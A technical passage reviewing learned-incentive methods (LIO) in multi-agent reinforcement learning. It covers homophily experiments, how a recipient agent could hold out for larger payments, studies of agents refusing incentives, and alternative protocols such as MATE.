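If every agent punishes with probability 0.6, contributes with probability 0.2 and defects with probability 0.2, the original difference is −0.063 and the new term is +0.08, so the sum slightly favours punishing. But if plain contributors outnumber punishers, the new term is negative and discourages punishing further. Homophily can therefore preserve a habit of punishing once it is common, but it doesn't establish one. As Dong and colleagues strengthened homophily, the share of starting points that led to cooperation levelled off at about 40%.

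In Cleanup and Harvest, an algorithm groups agents by how much they have recently harvested or cleaned. An extra training loss then penalises an agent for treating third parties differently from how others in its group treat them. If one harvester rewards a cleaner, the other harvesters learn to do so too.

Dong and colleagues describe one run of five-agent Cleanup in which, after about 2 million steps, one agent began rewarding cleaners while others collected apples without rewarding them, and the group's return fluctuated. From about 3.3 million steps, agents near the apples rewarded cleaners together and penalized agents that stood by the waste without cleaning. By 3.9 million steps, three agents were harvesting and two were cleaning.

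These agents don't use LIO's gradient. Each agent chooses whether to give every other agent a reward, a fine or nothing. It learns the value of these choices by Q-learning, from its environment rewards minus the cost of its incentives. The detailed plots of oscillating incentives come from the same agents without the homophily loss. Those are give-reward agents rather than LIO agents, so their instability doesn't directly test LIO. They also did worse than LIO in Cleanup with five and ten agents.

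Dong and colleagues provide a closer test with a variant they built from LIO's code, raising the weight on the incentive cost to 0.1. This variant did worse than the Q-learning agents without homophily in three-agent Cleanup and ten-agent Harvest. Dong and colleagues suggest that continuous incentives are harder to search than three fixed options. The higher weight could also explain the result, since standard LIO learned to cooperate in three-agent Cleanup.

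Homophily also changes the agents' objective by adding a loss. An agent that maximises only its own return would drop that loss and leave the other harvesters to provide the incentives. Homophily therefore suits groups whose designer controls every agent better than groups whose agents have different owners.

### When cooperation depends on the payment

LIO treats the recipient as a learner that incentives affect only through its next update. Suppose instead that A2 remembers what it received and pulls the lever only if the last payment was at least 1.2. The full derivative of A1's return now has two parts:

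$$\frac{dJ_1}{d\eta} = \left(\nabla_\eta \theta_2'\right)^\top \nabla_{\theta_2'} J_1 \; + \; \left.\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial \eta}\right|_{\theta_2'} .$$

The added term is the effect of the payment on A2's behaviour when A2's parameters stay the same. LIO leaves this term out, which is correct for an ordinary learner whose policy doesn't depend on past payments.

If A1 pays 1.2, A2 pulls every time. A2 then looks to A1 like a learner with a settled policy, so $\nabla_\eta \theta_2'$ is close to zero and a slightly smaller payment seems harmless. The cost term lowers the payment to 1.19, A2 stops pulling, and A1 loses 10 per episode to save 0.01. A1 may not recover, because the incentive for pulling gets no gradient from episodes in which A2 never pulls.

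#### Holding out for a higher price

A recipient that understands LIO can also use the remaining term to obtain larger incentives. In the lever example with a step size of 1, suppose A1 currently offers exactly 1, so its model of A2 predicts no change in the next update. If A2 pulls with probability $p$, A1 calculates a gain of $10\,[p(1-p)]^2$ and an expected loss of $p$ per unit of incentive.

| How often A2 pulls | Gain A1 calculates | Cost at full weight | What A1 does |
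|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.256 | 0.2 | Raises the offer |
| 50% | 0.625 | 0.5 | Raises the offer |
| 90% | 0.081 | 0.9 | Lowers the offer |
| 98% | 0.004 | 0.98 | Lowers the offer |

A1 raises its offer to a hesitant recipient and lowers it for a reliable one. If A2 deliberately pulls half the time, A1 treats it as a learner that a little more reward would persuade. The error comes from $\nabla_\eta \theta_2'$, which predicts a change that A2 does not intend to make. The validation trajectory would show that A2 still pulls half the time, but LIO's loss doesn't compare the predicted change with the real one.

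A2 loses nothing by hesitating when the offer is 1, since pulling then brings it no net reward. When the offer is 1.5, hesitating loses it an average of 0.25 per episode. The strategy is worthwhile if A2 expects to play long enough at the higher offer. Removing the cost term doesn't prevent this strategy because, although the offer then rises in every case, it rises nearly eight times as fast for a recipient that pulls half the time as for one that pulls 90% of the time.

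There seems to be no published experiment in which a recipient bargains with LIO in this way. Researchers have tested simpler forms of resistance.

### Refusing incentives

In *PIMbot*, Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023) modified one agent in a group of LIO agents to ignore the incentives it received but still give incentives to others. They ran each game ten times with simulated robots. The modified agent earned more than its partners in the prisoner's dilemma and in Escape Rooms with two and four agents.

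The group also solved the Escape Room sooner. With two agents it took 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000, and with four it took 10,500 instead of 14,000. An agent that ignores payments can't learn to pull the lever in return for them, so the group probably spent less time sorting out who would pull and who would leave. Ignoring payments doesn't help the group this way in the prisoner's dilemma, because the best joint outcome requires both agents to cooperate.

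Ignoring incentives therefore benefits an agent only if others don't do the same. If every agent ignored them, all would be ordinary learners, which fail in both games.

*Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, studies refusing incentives as a defence against exploitation. It measures exploitation as how much less an agent earns, counting incentives, than it would among independent learners without incentives. In a two-agent Escape Room with a door reward of 1.1 instead of 10, independent learners stood still and earned 0. With two LIO agents, one left by the door, while the other kept pulling the lever after the incentives had stopped and ended with a return below 0.

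Chelărescu then gave the agents an action that discards incoming incentives. Exploitation fell, but so did cooperation, and both agents ended up standing still.

The reduced door reward makes this a severe test because a payment has to be between 1 and 1.1 to benefit both agents. If the recipient discards a tenth of its payments while exploring, the payer must offer 1.11 to deliver 1 on average, which is more than the door is worth.

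Discarding incentives is also hard to learn as a bargaining tactic. LIO's incentives are never negative, so a recipient can't gain within an episode by discarding one. Discarding can help only if it leads the giver to offer more in later episodes, so the recipient has the same problem as an incentivizer with a give-reward action.

In Cleanup, Chelărescu found the opposite imbalance. When incentives counted as losses to the giver, the harvester ended with a return of about −60 and the cleaner with +100, while independent learners earned about 5 each. When the harvester reduced its incentives, the cleaner stopped cleaning. The cleaner wasn't bargaining, but it had a better alternative than the agent in the Escape Room, which only avoids a penalty when it stops pulling the lever, because a cleaner that wanders off can find apples.

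Yang and colleagues suggest future research on recipients that accept only some incentives. They also warn that an agent could misuse its incentive function to exploit others, and that preventing this remains an open problem.

#### Recipients that look ahead

Chelărescu proposes that the recipient run its own version of LIO's calculation, working out how the update from an incentive would affect its later return before accepting it. In the Escape Room, such a recipient could foresee that the incentives will stop once pulling the lever has become a habit. The thesis doesn't test this, and a calculation that covers only one update might not predict the loss, because the incentives stop only after many updates.

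If the incentivizer also looks ahead, each agent has to predict another agent that is predicting it. LIO's proof for the prisoner's dilemma doesn't cover this case, because both agents' policies there learn in the ordinary way. In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments with ordinary moves, groups of only shapers kept defecting, which gives some reason for caution.

Other researchers replace the learned incentive function with a protocol. In MATE, an agent sends a fixed reward to its neighbours when its own situation has improved. Each neighbour replies with a reward if it is also better off, counting the reward it received, and with a penalty if it is not. The recipient can respond at once, without learning a bargaining strategy. In Altmann and colleagues' DRIVE, agents exchange the differences between their rewards, so the size of a payment depends on the game's rewards rather than on a learned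 offer.

MATE is a protocol, so it works only if agents follow it. *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests it with agents that deviate from the protocol and with messages that fail to arrive. LIO's experiments include neither condition.
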